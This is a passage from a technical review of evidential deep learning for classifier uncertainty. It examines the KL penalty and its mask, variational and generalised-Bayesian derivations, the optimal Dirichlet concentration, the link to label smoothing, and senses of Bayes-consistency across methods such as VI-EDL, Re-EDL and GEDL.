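Every increase in e lowers the 2018 loss, so no finite value minimises it. Sensoy and colleagues proved a version of this, showing that the squared error of the mean always falls when the network adds evidence for the correct class. They presented it as an assurance that the loss fits the data. Tang and colleagues see the same property as the cause of overconfidence. They argue that a network can lower the loss by inflating its features and weights, and that it will then produce large amounts of evidence for random noise as well.

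However, the incentive weakens quickly. Going from 9 units to 10 lowers the loss by 0.009, while going from 99 to 100 lowers it by 0.00002. The second step lowers the expected cross-entropy by about ten times that amount, which may be why Sensoy and colleagues saw more extreme beliefs with the logarithmic losses.

Chen and colleagues measured the evidence that a real network assigned to CIFAR-10 test images. With the 2018 loss, the true class received an average of 283 units and the other nine classes together received 1.7. Without the KL penalty, the averages were 1,123 and 49. The penalty therefore reduces true-class evidence indirectly, even though its formula exempts the true class. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the loss acting on proportions, so the true class needs less evidence to reach the same probability when the other classes have almost none.

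They draw the opposite conclusion to Tang and colleagues. Their method, Re-EDL, drops the KL penalty. They object that it pushes the evidence for every wrong class to zero on every image, even though a badly written 3 may look something like an 8. In their experiment, removing the penalty from the standard loss raised accuracy from 88.5% to 90.2% and improved OOD detection. So, at least on that test, large evidence is not harmful in itself. Detection depends on whether familiar images get more evidence than unfamiliar ones.

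Re-EDL also drops the variance term, because a variance of zero would require infinite evidence. The same is true of the squared error of the mean, which is 6/S² in the three-class example and reaches zero only as S goes to infinity. Dropping the variance term therefore weakens the pressure toward infinite evidence but does not remove it. Re-EDL still averaged 830 units of evidence for the true class.

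### The variational reconstruction

Tang and colleagues call their method VI-EDL. They start from the counting rule for Dirichlet distributions, with the class evidence in place of observed counts, so the approximate posterior is

q(π) = Dir(e(x) + α₀).

With a prior of ones, α = e + α₀ is the 2018 formula, but it is not clear that the formula follows from the argument. The counting rule assumes counts drawn from a multinomial with probabilities π. The bound that Tang and colleagues then maximise contains only the label, not counts, and gives the label a different likelihood. In that bound, α = e + α₀ is a choice of family for q, and it prevents any parameter from falling below its prior value. Belief matching uses an exponential instead, and variational inference permits either choice.

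The larger change is to the penalty. The bound's KL divergence from q to the prior includes the true class, so true-class evidence is no longer masked. In the table above, this raises the penalty at 99 units of true-class evidence from 0 to 6.557. With β = 1 and no evidence for the other two classes, the total loss is lowest at about half a unit of true-class evidence.

This term is new to the 2018 line of work, but belief matching already had it in 2020. *Uncertainty Estimation by Fisher Information-based Evidential Deep Learning* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) had also already added a penalty to restrain evidence for the true class, although Tang and colleagues write that earlier variants of evidential deep learning fail to do so. The 2023 method, I-EDL, subtracts a multiple of the log determinant of the Dirichlet's Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the density responds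 to a change in its parameters. In the three-class example, the negative log determinant is −0.2 with no evidence, 3.9 at 9 units and 8.5 at 99. It keeps growing while the squared error levels off, so it eventually outweighs the gain from more evidence.

The bound replaces the mask, but VI-EDL keeps two practical devices from 2018. It phases the KL term in over a warm-up period, and it uses a tuned weight to set the strength of that penalty. Tang and colleagues report using validation data to choose a weight of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 0.1 for BloodMNIST, a set of blood-cell images, although the search range they give elsewhere in the paper stops at 0.1.

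Nor does the bound supply the last component, a new output layer. An ordinary final layer computes a score from the length of the feature vector and the angle it makes with a weight vector. Doubling the length doubles the score, so an image that strongly excites the network for irrelevant reasons, such as an unusual stain on a tissue slide, can receive a great deal of evidence. VI-EDL's layer uses the angle alone:

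e_k = softplus(γ (cos(h, r_k) − c)), where softplus(z) = log(1 + exp(z)).

Here h is the feature vector of the image, r_k is a learned prototype for class k, γ is a scale and c is a threshold. The cosine cannot exceed 1, so the evidence for a class is at most softplus(γ(1 − c)). With γ = 10 and c = 0.5, that maximum is about 5.

The network learns γ and c along with its other parameters, so the limit that Tang and colleagues describe as strict can change during training. If training raises γ to 1,000, the limit becomes 500. For fixed γ and c, the layer stops long feature vectors from producing more evidence, which an ordinary layer cannot do, but it doesn't guarantee low evidence for unfamiliar images, since their features may point towards a prototype. In the paper's ablation on CIFAR-10, adding the cosine layer alone improved OOD detection against house-number images about as much as adding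 the KL term alone, so VI-EDL's benchmark results don't test the bound by itself.

### Is adding one optimal?

Tang and colleagues also claim to prove that the prior of ones is the best choice. Their argument uses a generalisation bound, a guarantee that with high probability the average loss on new data exceeds the average loss on the training data by no more than a certain amount. Write A for the sum of the prior's parameters and n for the number of training examples. They assume that the uncertainty A/S never falls below some minimum u_min, which limits the total evidence to A(1/u_min − 1). The main part of the allowed gap is then proportional to

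(C A + β)(1/u_min − 1) / √n,

multiplied by factors for the size of the inputs and the weights. C is a positive number that depends on the number of classes, on β and on the smallest prior parameter. The expression grows with A, so the smallest permitted prior gives the tightest guarantee. Tang and colleagues require every prior parameter to be at least 1, and conclude that a vector of ones is optimal.

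The proof arrives at a vector of ones because it requires every parameter to be at least 1. With a minimum of 2, the same reasoning would give a vector of twos. The constraint is meant to avoid densities that become infinite at the edge of the probability simplex, but a Dirichlet density with parameters below 1 still integrates to one. Joo and colleagues argued for such priors in belief matching. In Re-EDL, Chen and colleagues used validation data to choose the value and got 0.8 for CIFAR-10 and 0.1 for the handwritten digits of MNIST. The proof doesn't rule out these values because it covers only parameters of at least 1.

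The theorem gives an upper bound on the VI-EDL loss, which includes the divergence from the prior, so changing the prior changes the loss being bounded. A smaller bound under one prior therefore does not show that the network makes fewer errors than it would under another.

The proof also contains an algebra error. One step divides the class evidence by its largest permitted total, M, and bounds the complexity of the rescaled network by an expression that contains 1/M. Multiplying by M to undo the rescaling should cancel this factor, but the final formula keeps M and drops 1/M. Since M is proportional to A, this error causes the growth with A.

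With the missing factor restored, the prior affects the gap only through the constant that measures how fast the loss can change with the network's output. That constant contains the terms β/A and β divided by the smallest prior parameter, and both shrink as the prior grows. For three classes, the part multiplied by β is 3.33 for a prior of ones and 2.67 for a prior of twos. The corrected guarantee would therefore be tighter with a larger prior, so the theorem does not support α = e + 1.

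### A Gaussian for labels that take only K values

The squared error in VI-EDL comes from its Gaussian likelihood for the label vector **y**, which has mean π and variance σ² in each direction. The negative log-likelihood is ‖**y** − π‖² / (2σ²) plus a constant. Averaging it over q gives the expected squared-error loss from 2018, divided by 2σ², plus the same constant. Deng and colleagues had already published this interpretation in 2023.

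With a Gaussian likelihood of variance σ², multiplying the negative bound by 2σ² leaves the squared error plus 2σ² times the KL term. Every KL weight in the VI-EDL loss therefore corresponds to the exact bound for some σ². A weight of 1 corresponds to σ² = 0.5, the CIFAR-10 weight of 0.5 to σ² = 0.25, and the BloodMNIST weight of 0.1 to σ² = 0.05. Choosing the weight amounts to an assumption about how noisy the labels are, whereas in the categorical model any weight other than 1 departs from the ELBO.

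The trouble is that **y** is not a continuous quantity. With three classes it can only be (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1), whereas the Gaussian spreads its probability over all of three-dimensional space, including points such as (0.3, −0.2, 1.4) that no label can occupy. Its values at the three possible labels do not add up to one. To turn them into probabilities, we can divide each by their sum. For label k,

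‖**y** − π‖² = 1 − 2π_k + Σ π_j²,

and only the middle term differs between labels. The rest cancels in the division, which leaves

p(label k | π) = exp(π_k/σ²) / Σ exp(π_j/σ²).

This is a softmax applied to the class probabilities. If π_k were the probability of class k, the normalised model would have to give label k probability π_k. For π = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), it gives label 1 a probability of 0.67 when σ² = 0.5, 0.89 when σ² = 0.25 and more than 0.99999 when σ² = 0.05. With σ² = 0.5, even π = (1, 0, 0) gives label 1 a probability of only 0.79. No single variance reproduces π_k in every case, since matching 0.8 in the first example requires σ² = 0.34, while matching 0.6 for π = (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) requires σ² = 0.36.

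Normalising the likelihood would also mean that the loss is no longer squared error, because the sum in the denominator depends on π, and so on the network. Leaving the likelihood unnormalised keeps the squared error but gives a bound on the log density of a continuous vector, when the quantity of interest is the log probability of a label. With three classes and σ² = 0.05, the density can reach 5.7, whereas a probability cannot exceed 1. VI-EDL still treats π as class probabilities when it makes a prediction, since it reports α_k/S as the probability of class k.

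Squared error is still a reasonable loss, because the squared error of the mean is the Brier score, and the true class probabilities minimise its expected value whatever distribution is assumed for **y**. But the bound was also supposed to justify interpreting the width of the Dirichlet q as approximately the width of a posterior over class probabilities, and it can't do that here because the Gaussian model has no class probabilities.

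### Updating beliefs with a loss

Liu and colleagues have a way of keeping squared error without relying on a Gaussian. They use generalised Bayesian updating, in which a loss ℓ(π, **y**) takes the place of the negative log-likelihood. The updated distribution is

q*(π) ∝ p(π) exp(−w ℓ(π, **y**)),

and it minimises w E_q[ℓ] + KL(q ‖ p). The number w says how heavily the data count against the prior. With ℓ = −log π_y, w is simply the pseudo-count ν, and w = 1 gives ordinary Bayes' rule. With squared error as ℓ, dividing through by w gives the expected squared error plus β times the KL term, where β = 1/w.

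This answers the objection about normalisation, because a loss is not a probability distribution over labels and does not have to sum to one. But it loses much of the bound's appeal, because without a likelihood there is no marginal likelihood p(y) for the objective to bound from below. The weight w = 1 also no longer follows from probability theory, so whoever trains the network has to choose w on other grounds.

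The coin from earlier shows how the meaning of the distribution changes. Let p be the chance of heads, and suppose that the prior is flat, w = 1, and one toss comes up heads. Bayes' rule gives Dir(2, 1), whose density is zero at p = 0 because the toss has ruled out a coin that cannot land heads. The squared-error update gives a density proportional to exp(−2(1 − p)²). Its normalized value at p = 0 is 0.23, so this update does not rule out a coin that cannot land heads, even after a toss of heads.

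With many tosses, the two updates differ in width. After n tosses, the squared-error update is close to a normal curve with standard deviation 0.5/√n, whatever share of the tosses came up heads. The Bayesian posterior has standard deviation √(h(1 − h)/n), where h is that share. For 2,000 tosses with half of them heads, both give 0.011. If 90% are heads, the Bayesian value drops to 0.0067 and the squared-error value stays at 0.011. A larger w would correct the second case but make the curve too narrow in the first. Generalised updating is legitimate, but the width of a Dirichlet fitted to its result does not have the usual meaning of a posterior's width.

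Liu and colleagues' own method, Generalized Evidential Deep Learning (GEDL), avoids this problem because it uses the categorical likelihood. Their squared-error argument is about earlier methods.

### The variants in one scheme

In GEDL's scheme, an evidential method consists of a prior strength W, a KL weight and a training objective. This lets us compare variants that different groups built to fix different faults. R-EDL is the earlier conference version of Re-EDL. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (Pandey, Choi and Yu, 2025) extends a successor of RED to more activation functions.

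| Method | Prior strength W | KL weight | Training objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDL (2018) | K | min(1, t/10) | Expected squared error, masked KL |
| R-EDL | Tuned | min(1, t/10) | Squared error of the mean, masked KL |
| I-EDL | K | min(1, t/10) | Weighted squared error, determinant penalty, masked KL |
| RED | K | min(1, t/10) on wrong classes | As EDL, plus a reward for correct evidence |
| GEDL | Falls from K towards 0.5 | Rises to 1 | Expected cross-entropy, KL on all classes |

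The weights in I-EDL come from a modified Gaussian. Deng and colleagues were concerned about ambiguous images, such as a 4 that resembles a 9, where a single label penalises reasonable evidence for the other digit. They give the Gaussian a larger variance for classes with more evidence, which reduces the penalty for errors on those classes. The weight on a class's squared error is ψ′(α_k), which falls from 1.64 with no evidence to 0.11 with 9 units. In the scheme of Liu and colleagues, I-EDL is generalised updating with a different loss and an additional regulariser.

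RED pushes in the opposite direction from VI-EDL by adding a term that encourages evidence for the correct class. Pandey and colleagues prove that a training image with zero evidence for every class contributes no gradient, so the network cannot learn from the images that are hardest for it. The cause is the activation function that keeps evidence non-negative. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, is flat wherever its output is zero, and the slopes of softplus and the exponential approach zero as their outputs do. Pandey and colleagues report about 36% accuracy for an evidential ReLU network on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, which is nearly 40 points below an ordinary softmax classifier. RED weights the added term by the vacuity, so the term acts most strongly on images with little evidence.

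Liu and colleagues interpret this reward as a larger pseudo-count for correctly classified images. That is a fair description, but a penalty on true-class evidence fits the scheme just as easily, so the scheme gives no reason to prefer either proposal.

The same is true of GEDL's own settings. Its prior strength is

W = (K + C_w K E) / (1 + K E),

where E is the total class evidence for the image and C_w is a constant, 0.5 in the main experiments. With ten classes, W is 10 when there is no evidence, 1.36 after one unit and 0.59 after ten. A quantity that depends on what the network has concluded about the image is not a prior in the ordinary sense. Liu and colleagues block gradients through W, so the network cannot lower its loss by manipulating the formula directly, but W still changes as the evidence does.

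The KL weight also follows a schedule. Its reciprocal, the pseudo-count ν, is 100 divided by a running sum of the average total concentration during training, with a minimum of 1. As in 2018, the weight therefore climbs to 1 and stays there, but the pace now depends on the network's outputs. GEDL ends at the weight that Bayes' rule requires, an improvement in principle over a tuned β, but the schedule still depends on two constants that the theory does not determine.

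### Why the mask does not fit

The mask is the only part of the 2018 loss that neither derivation recovers. Liu and colleagues come closest by setting the approximate posterior to Dir(α̃) in the KL term and to Dir(α) in the expected squared error, which gives the 2018 formula. But a variational objective must use the same q in both terms, so the 2018 loss is not the bound for any one distribution. Using α̃ in both would remove the true class's evidence from the loss, so the network would have no reason to produce any. Using α in both gives the unmasked loss.

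Deng and colleagues try another justification, in which the prior depends on the label. They give the true class a large prior parameter and every other class a 1, and then "simplify" the resulting divergence to the masked version. If the large parameter is 100, the divergence from Dir(100, 1, 1) is zero when the network outputs exactly those values and rises to 2.80 when it outputs (1000, 1, 1), so this prior would have discouraged excessive evidence for the true class. The masked penalty is zero in both cases, so the simplification removes the penalty on excessive evidence.

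Deng and colleagues justify including a KL term with a PAC-Bayesian theorem, a guarantee about how well randomised predictors generalise. The theorem's prior and posterior are distributions over whole predictors, in effect over network weights. Deng and colleagues instead use the Dirichlet distribution for a single image, a case the theorem does not cover.

Published descriptions of the mask are not always accurate either. The comparison table in GEDL describes the 2018 penalty as applying only to misclassified samples. In fact, the formula applies it to every sample and leaves out only the true class. An image with output (10, 5, 1) whose true class is the first is correctly classified, but it is still penalized for the 5.

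Liu and colleagues drop the mask because it makes the regularisation inconsistent. In their ablation, this change alone improved OOD detection and lowered accuracy by about two points. Their Bayesian account therefore applies to the unmasked loss, as does that of Tang and colleagues. Later theoretical work often makes the same change and still calls the method evidential deep learning, but its results do not automatically apply to networks trained with the masked loss from 2018. In particular, the class evidence for a training example has a finite optimum when the KL term covers all classes, but the mask removes that optimum for the true class.

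## What does the bound regularise, and what is its optimum?

When the KL term covers every class, the loss on a training example has a finite minimum. With the categorical likelihood used in belief matching, an exact formula gives the total concentration and predictive mean that an ideally trained network would reach at that minimum. The formula depends on the prior, the true class probabilities and the KL weight β, but not on the number of training examples.

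### From one label to a population of labels

For an input x with label y, the weighted loss is

L = −E_q[log π_y] + β KL(q ‖ Dir(α₀)).

Multiplying L by the pseudo-count ν = 1/β leaves the minimum where it was and lets us put everything under one average:

νL = E_q[log q(π) − log Dir(π; α₀) − ν log π_y]

The log density of the prior already contains the term (α₀,y − 1) log π_y. Adding ν log π_y raises the coefficient by ν, and the result is the log density of Dir(α₀ + ν**y**) up to a constant. Hence

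νL = KL(q ‖ Dir(α₀ + ν**y**)) + constant,

and the loss is lowest when the network outputs α₀ + ν**y**.

Now suppose that the same input turns up many times, with labels drawn from its true class probabilities η(x). The label affects the loss only through ν log π_y, and the average of that term over the labels is ν Σ η_k log π_k. Each class's coefficient therefore rises by νη_k, which gives

ν E[L] = KL(q ‖ Dir(α₀ + νη(x))) + constant.

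The best output is now α₀ + νη(x). For a blurred photograph that people label "cat" 70% of the time and "dog" 30%, a two-class network with a prior of ones and ν = 100 should output (71, 31). The same rule, with ν = 1 and observed frequencies in place of η(x), gives the earlier best shared output of (1.5, 1.5, 1) for two identical images with labels 1 and 2.

The formula uses the average of the labels, but Bayes' rule for a single unknown π uses their sum. If an image appears 100 times in a three-class training set, always with label 1, Bayes' rule gives Dir(101, 1, 1). The loss with β = 1 still has its minimum at (2, 1, 1).

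Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, prove a more general version. For any prior p(π) and any fixed likelihood p(y | π), minimising the expected loss amounts to fitting the network's distribution to the target

p*(π | x) ∝ p(π) exp(ν E[log p(y | π)]),

where the expectation is over labels drawn from η(x). With a Dirichlet prior and a categorical likelihood, the target is Dir(α₀ + νη(x)). The network reaches it under ideal conditions: it can represent any function of x, the optimiser finds the global minimum, and the loss is an average over the true data distribution instead of a finite sample.

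The theorem also shows that several methods with different justifications share an objective. Andrey Malinin and Mark Gales introduced prior networks in 2018 and revised them in 2019, without using a variational argument. They chose Dir(α₀ + ν**y**) as the target for each labelled image and set ν by hand to 100 or 1,000. Shen and colleagues show that, apart from an extra term for OOD training data, the 2019 version has the same optimum as belief matching. This counts against the claim that the bound replaces ad hoc choices with Bayesian reasoning. The variational derivation explains why the target is a Dirichlet, but someone still has to choose ν.

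The 2018 prior networks used KL(target ‖ q) instead of KL(q ‖ target). With noisy labels, that direction fits q to a mixture of the targets for the separate labels. For example, with two equally likely labels, a prior of ones and ν = 100, the mixture of Dir(101, 1) and Dir(1, 101) has one peak near each end and almost nothing in the middle. A Dirichlet fitted to this mixture has to spread out to cover both ends, and Shen and colleagues suggest this may reduce accuracy. The belief-matching optimum is instead Dir(51, 51), which has a single narrow peak at 0.5.

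Squared error also has a fixed target, but it isn't a Dirichlet. The average of ‖**y** − π‖² over the labels is ‖π − η(x)‖² plus a constant. With a flat prior, the target is therefore proportional to exp(−ν‖π − η(x)‖²), a normal density centred on η(x) and cut off at the edges of the probability simplex. The network can only output a Dirichlet, so its optimum is the one nearest this target, which has no simple formula. This applies to the method of Tang and colleagues, where the KL weight again determines how narrow the target is. The theorem doesn't cover I-EDL, because I-EDL's likelihood depends on the network's output and the term that would otherwise be constant changes during training.

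### A separate unknown for every example

This Bayesian method averages labels instead of counting them because the model behind the loss gives each training example i its own vector of class probabilities π_i, drawn independently of the others. With the likelihood raised to the power ν, the exact posterior for example i is Dir(α₀ + ν**y**_i). Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi prove in *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning* that fitting one network to all these posteriors at once is the same as minimising the weighted loss over the training set.

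They attribute this loss to the 2018 paper by Sensoy and colleagues, but the loss has a categorical likelihood and no mask, so the theorem applies to belief matching. The result needs a further qualification when ν is not 1, because the powers π_k^ν do not sum to one over the labels. Carlotti and colleagues accept this and treat the tempered likelihood as a pseudo-likelihood, as generalised Bayesian methods do.

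Exact inference in this model returns the prior for any new image, even after ten thousand photographs labelled "cat". Carlotti and colleagues also consider a variant in which identical inputs share one π. This variant adds up the labels of identical inputs, so the image with 100 copies gets the posterior Dir(101, 1, 1), but an input that differs by a single pixel still gets the prior. Exact repeats practically never occur with continuous inputs, so the variant reduces to the original model.

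Inputs therefore share information only through the network, which gives similar outputs to images with similar internal features. The prior does not make similar images more likely to have similar class probabilities, and the posterior does not include uncertainty about whether the network has generalised correctly from one image to another. The width of the output Dirichlet cannot reflect that uncertainty, which is a large part of what people mean by epistemic uncertainty.

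The total concentration doesn't show whether the network has memorised its training labels. On the blurred photograph, the total is 102 whether the network has memorised the label and outputs (101, 1) or (1, 101), or has learned the true probabilities and outputs (71, 31).

Carlotti and colleagues checked the predicted total on artificial data. They drew 100,000 points from two well-separated clusters and trained a small network for each of six values of ν. The formula for the vacuity is K/(S₀ + ν), where S₀ is the sum of the prior parameters, here 2. The mean vacuity on the training points agreed with the formula, at 0.667 for ν = 1, 0.167 for ν = 10 and 0.004 for ν = 500. Such well-separated clusters are easy for the optimiser, and a harder dataset could leave a network further from its optimum.

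### What the KL term holds in place

The quantity that the bound regularises most directly is the total concentration. Summing the optimal parameters gives

S = S₀ + ν,

because the class probabilities add up to one. This value is the same for a clear photograph and a blurred one, and for a common breed of dog and a rare one. It is a target and not merely a ceiling, since the loss penalises a training image with too little class evidence as well as one with too much.

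Through S, the KL term also changes the prediction. The predictive mean at the optimum is

m_k = (α₀,k + νη_k(x)) / (S₀ + ν),

a weighted average of the prior mean and the true class probabilities, with weights S₀ and ν. A smaller ν brings the prediction closer to the prior.

The gradient shows how training approaches this point. Write t = α₀ + νη(x) for the target and T = S₀ + ν for its total. The direction that lowers the loss is

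−∂L/∂α_k = β[(t_k − α_k) ψ′(α_k) − (T − S) ψ′(S)].

For one label and β = 1, this is the gradient of Joo and colleagues given earlier. Their printed formula for other values of β evaluates ψ′ at rescaled parameters, an error that changes the size of the gradient but not where it vanishes. The first term moves α_k towards its own target. The second term lowers every parameter while the total is below its target, because a higher total reduces the expected log probability of every class.

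The two terms can conflict, but they cannot leave the Dirichlet parameters stuck at a wrong answer. In matrix form, the right-hand side is β times the Fisher information matrix of the Dirichlet times the vector t − α. That matrix is positive definite, so the product is zero only when α = t. This guarantee does not extend to the network's weights, because one change to the weights alters the outputs for many images.

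The direction is easiest to see when the wrong classes are already at their prior value of 1. For the labelled class, the expression reduces to

−∂L/∂α_y = β(1 + ν − α_y)[ψ′(α_y) − ψ′(S)].

The function ψ′ is decreasing, so the square bracket is positive. The loss pushes the true class's evidence up while it is below ν and down once it exceeds ν. With the exact bound, ν is one unit of evidence, and with β = 0.01 it is 100 units.

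The loss builds up evidence quickly but removes an excess slowly, because the two pushes differ greatly in strength. With ten classes, β = 0.01 and the exponential output of belief matching, the upward push on the labelled class's logit is 1.54 when every parameter is 1. At 1,000 units of evidence, ten times the target, the downward push is only 0.08. Each wrong class also starts with a small downward push of 0.11, although its parameter is already at its target, so the parameter can dip below 1 for a while and return as the total rises.

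None of this constrains the model's output on inputs absent from the training distribution. Shen and colleagues trained belief matching on points from three clusters in a plane and found that its uncertainty did not separate the clusters from the empty space around them. When they replaced the loss with the squared difference between log α and log(α₀ + ν**y**), the uncertainty maps behaved similarly. In this test, then, the behaviour depended on the numerical target and not on the variational loss. However, for two equally likely labels and ν = 100, the squared loss has its minimum near α = (10, 10), while the variational loss has its minimum at (51, 51).

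Shen and colleagues therefore compare these methods to energy-based OOD detectors, which learn a score called the energy that should be low on familiar inputs and high on unfamiliar ones. If the energy is −log S, the evidential target sets it near −log ν on familiar inputs. Some methods also train on OOD examples, with a high target energy. Belief matching doesn't, so a new kind of input gets low concentration only if the network happens to produce it.

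### Ten classes and a noiseless label

Suppose there are ten classes, the prior is a vector of ones, and the label is certain, so that η(x) is 1 for one class and 0 for the rest. The optimal parameters are then 1 + ν for the true class and 1 for the others. The last column below gives the average entropy of the vectors π drawn from the Dirichlet. Many papers use this average to measure aleatoric uncertainty.

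| KL weight β | Pseudo-count ν | Total concentration | Top-class probability | Vacuity | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 11 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.93 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 20 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.49 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 110 | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1,010 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

The first row is the exact ELBO. A network that optimised it perfectly, with unlimited data and no label noise, would give the correct class a probability of 0.18 and each wrong class 0.09, which is close to a uniform guess. The bound prevents overconfidence here only by requiring extreme underconfidence about labels that are certain.

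The problem may not lower accuracy, because the correct class still has the highest probability. In Joo and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, accuracy held steady up to a prior concentration of about 55 per class. At that value, with β = 1, the ideal probabilities are 0.102 for the correct class and 0.100 for each of the others.

Usable probabilities therefore require a smaller KL weight, and the more classes there are, the smaller it must be. With a prior of ones, a top-class probability of 0.9 requires ν = 80 for ten classes and ν = 8,990 for a thousand. For ImageNet, which has photographs in a thousand classes, Joo and colleagues used β = 0.001 with one network, which gives an ideal top-class probability of 0.50 on a noiseless image, and β = 0.0001 with a larger network, which gives 0.91.

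In the 2018 loss of Sensoy and colleagues, the KL weight can reach 1 and the model can still make confident predictions, because a mask exempts the true class from the KL penalty. With a categorical likelihood and an unmasked KL term, the weight must be much smaller to allow the same confidence.

Better OOD detection is another reason to lower β. Shen and colleagues trained evidential methods on CIFAR-10 with β set to 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, and tested them against four sets of unfamiliar images. Smaller values generally gave better detection, and 0.0001 became the default in their experiments. At that value, the target concentration for ten classes is 10,010. A high target for familiar images leaves more room for unfamiliar ones to fall below it. Like the Re-EDL results, these findings suggest that large amounts of class evidence are not harmful in themselves.

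The last two columns of the table show that both uncertainty scores depend on β. The label has no randomness, so its aleatoric uncertainty is zero, yet the average entropy ranges from 1.93 to 0.07. Shen and colleagues found that the entropy also depends on β in trained networks. Vacuity ranges from 0.91 to 0.01, although the image and the data stay the same. An absolute value of either score therefore means little without the KL weight, and a threshold such as "refer the case to a doctor if vacuity exceeds 0.2" would have to change whenever β did.

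### The same mean as label smoothing

With a prior of ones, we can rewrite the optimal mean as

m_k = (1 − ε) η_k(x) + ε/K, where ε = K/(K + ν).

This is label smoothing with mixing weight ε, because a network that minimises cross-entropy on the softened labels (1 − ε)**y** + ε/K outputs exactly this m_k. The mixing weight is also the vacuity at the optimum, because S = K + ν. Vacuity on a training image therefore equals the fraction of the prediction that comes from the uniform prior, and the choice of β fixes that fraction in advance.

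Under this correspondence, a common smoothing weight of 0.1 gives ν = 9K, which means β = 0.011 for ten classes and β = 0.00011 for a thousand. Joo and colleagues used β = 0.0001 for their larger ImageNet model. This is equivalent to a smoothing weight of 0.09, so its effect on the ideal prediction is close to that of the common setting.

Other researchers have connected label smoothing to the Dirichlet distribution in different ways. *Deep Probabilistic Supervision for Image Classification* (2025) trains networks on the mean of a Dirichlet and recovers label smoothing as a special case. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) adapts an earlier proof that label smoothing is maximum a posteriori estimation, which finds the peak of the posterior, under a Dirichlet prior that is the same for every input. Because a prior of ones doesn't move the peak, this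 estimation needs a different prior, 1 + β per class, to match the mean that belief matching reaches with KL weight β.

Joo and colleagues contrast their method with label smoothing on the grounds that, in their method, the prior's influence fades as an image accumulates labels. This is true of the posterior they define but not of the loss they train with, whose optimum has the same ε whether an image has one label or a thousand.

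However, cross-entropy on softened labels does not constrain S, while belief matching also fits S, and the two losses have different gradients on the way to the optimum. To isolate the effect of the KL term, Joo and colleagues trained a 50-layer network without it. The table gives the resulting test error rates.

| Training loss | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-100 error |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 5.76% | 25.00% |
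| Belief matching without the KL term | 5.68% | 24.69% |
| Belief matching | 5.59% | 23.86% |

On CIFAR-100, most of the improvement over the softmax came from the KL term. The differences on CIFAR-10 were hardly larger than the variation between training runs. With the KL term, the features in the network's last hidden layer covered a smaller range and formed tighter clusters by class, as others had already observed with label smoothing. Joo and colleagues conjectured that the KL term and label smoothing have similar effects, and the formula for m_k supports this conjecture. But they compared belief matching only with an ordinary softmax, dropout and an ensemble, so we can't tell from the experiments whether it would have outperformed a softmax trained with smoothed labels.

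### Why a small KL weight is not a small prior

For a single label, lowering the KL weight gave the same prediction as lowering the prior, but a narrower distribution. The same holds at the population optimum, which is 1 + νη(x) for a prior of ones with weight β, and β + η(x) for a prior of β per class with the exact bound. Since νβ = 1,

1 + νη_k(x) = ν(β + η_k(x)),

and the common factor ν cancels in the mean. The total is K + ν with the small KL weight and only 1 + Kβ with the small prior.

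The difference is clearest for an ambiguous image. With two classes, true probabilities of one half each, and β = 0.01, both networks predict 0.5. The small KL weight gives Dir(51, 51), under which the probability of the first class is almost certainly close to 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Taken literally, this means that the image is equally likely to belong to either class. The small prior gives Dir(0.51, 0.51), whose density is highest near 0 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.35. Taken literally, this means that the image probably belongs clearly to one class but we don't know which.

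The small KL weight makes the distribution narrow because it has the same effect as counting each label ν times. Dir(51, 51) therefore implies 100 observations that were never made.

Vacuity is the same in both cases. Liu and colleagues define it for a general prior as the prior strength divided by S, which gives 2/102 for the small KL weight and 0.02/1.02 for the small prior, both 0.0196. But mutual information, the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty, is 0.005 for Dir(51, 51) and 0.30 for Dir(0.51, 0.51). Two networks with identical predictions and vacuity can therefore differ in mutual information by a factor of about 60 purely because one designer lowered the KL weight and the other lowered the prior.

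## In what senses can the result be called Bayes-consistent?

"Bayes-consistent" can mean that an output is the exact posterior of a stated model (coherence), that a loss leads to the same decisions as the best possible classifier (decision consistency), or that a posterior narrows around the true value as data accumulate (concentration). In belief matching, one of these properties can hold without the others, and a KL weight that ensures one can rule out another.

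### Coherence with Bayes' rule

For one label and β = 1, the loss has its minimum at α₀ + **y**, the exact posterior of the model behind belief matching. A network that reaches this minimum on every training image is coherent on those images. If the labels are noisy, it can reach the minimum only by memorising them. For the blurred photograph that people label "cat" 70% of the time, a flat prior gives the exact posterior Dir(2, 1) after "cat" and Dir(1, 2) after "dog". The best output for the whole population of labels is Dir(1.7, 1.3), whose average divergence from the two posteriors is 0.20 nats.

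Changing β breaks coherence even for a single label. Suppose two people will each label the same photograph, and the prior is flat. Under the model, the probability that both choose "cat" is 1/3, and the probability that the first does is 1/2. Once the first has chosen "cat", the probability that the second agrees must be (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3, which is the mean of Dir(2, 1). With β = 0.01, the update gives Dir(101, 1) and a probability of 0.99. Someone who accepted bets priced at 1/3, 1/2 and 0.99 for these three events would lose money to a careful opponent whichever labels came up.

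McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, give a general test. An update that multiplies the prior by exp(−wℓ(π, **y**)), for some loss ℓ and weight w, is ordinary Bayesian conditioning only if that factor is a likelihood, apart from a multiplier g that depends on the data alone. In belief matching the factor is π_y^ν, so the multipliers must satisfy

Σ g_k π_k^ν = 1 for every π.

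Making class k certain shows that g_k = 1. Splitting the probability equally between two classes then gives a sum of 2^(1−ν), which equals 1 only if ν = 1. (The version of the test that McAlinn and Takanashi print leaves out the multipliers, so it rejects some legitimate likelihoods, but the verdict here is the same.)

The log marginal likelihood loses its usual meaning when ν differs from 1. With two classes and a flat prior, averaging π_y^ν over the prior gives 1/(1 + ν) for each label. The two values add up to one when ν = 1, but when ν = 100 they are 1/101 each and add up to about 0.02, so the average is no longer the probability of a label. McAlinn and Takanashi show that ratios of such averages are not Bayes factors, the usual Bayesian measure of how strongly data favour one model over another. They recommend comparing models by their predictions on new data instead.

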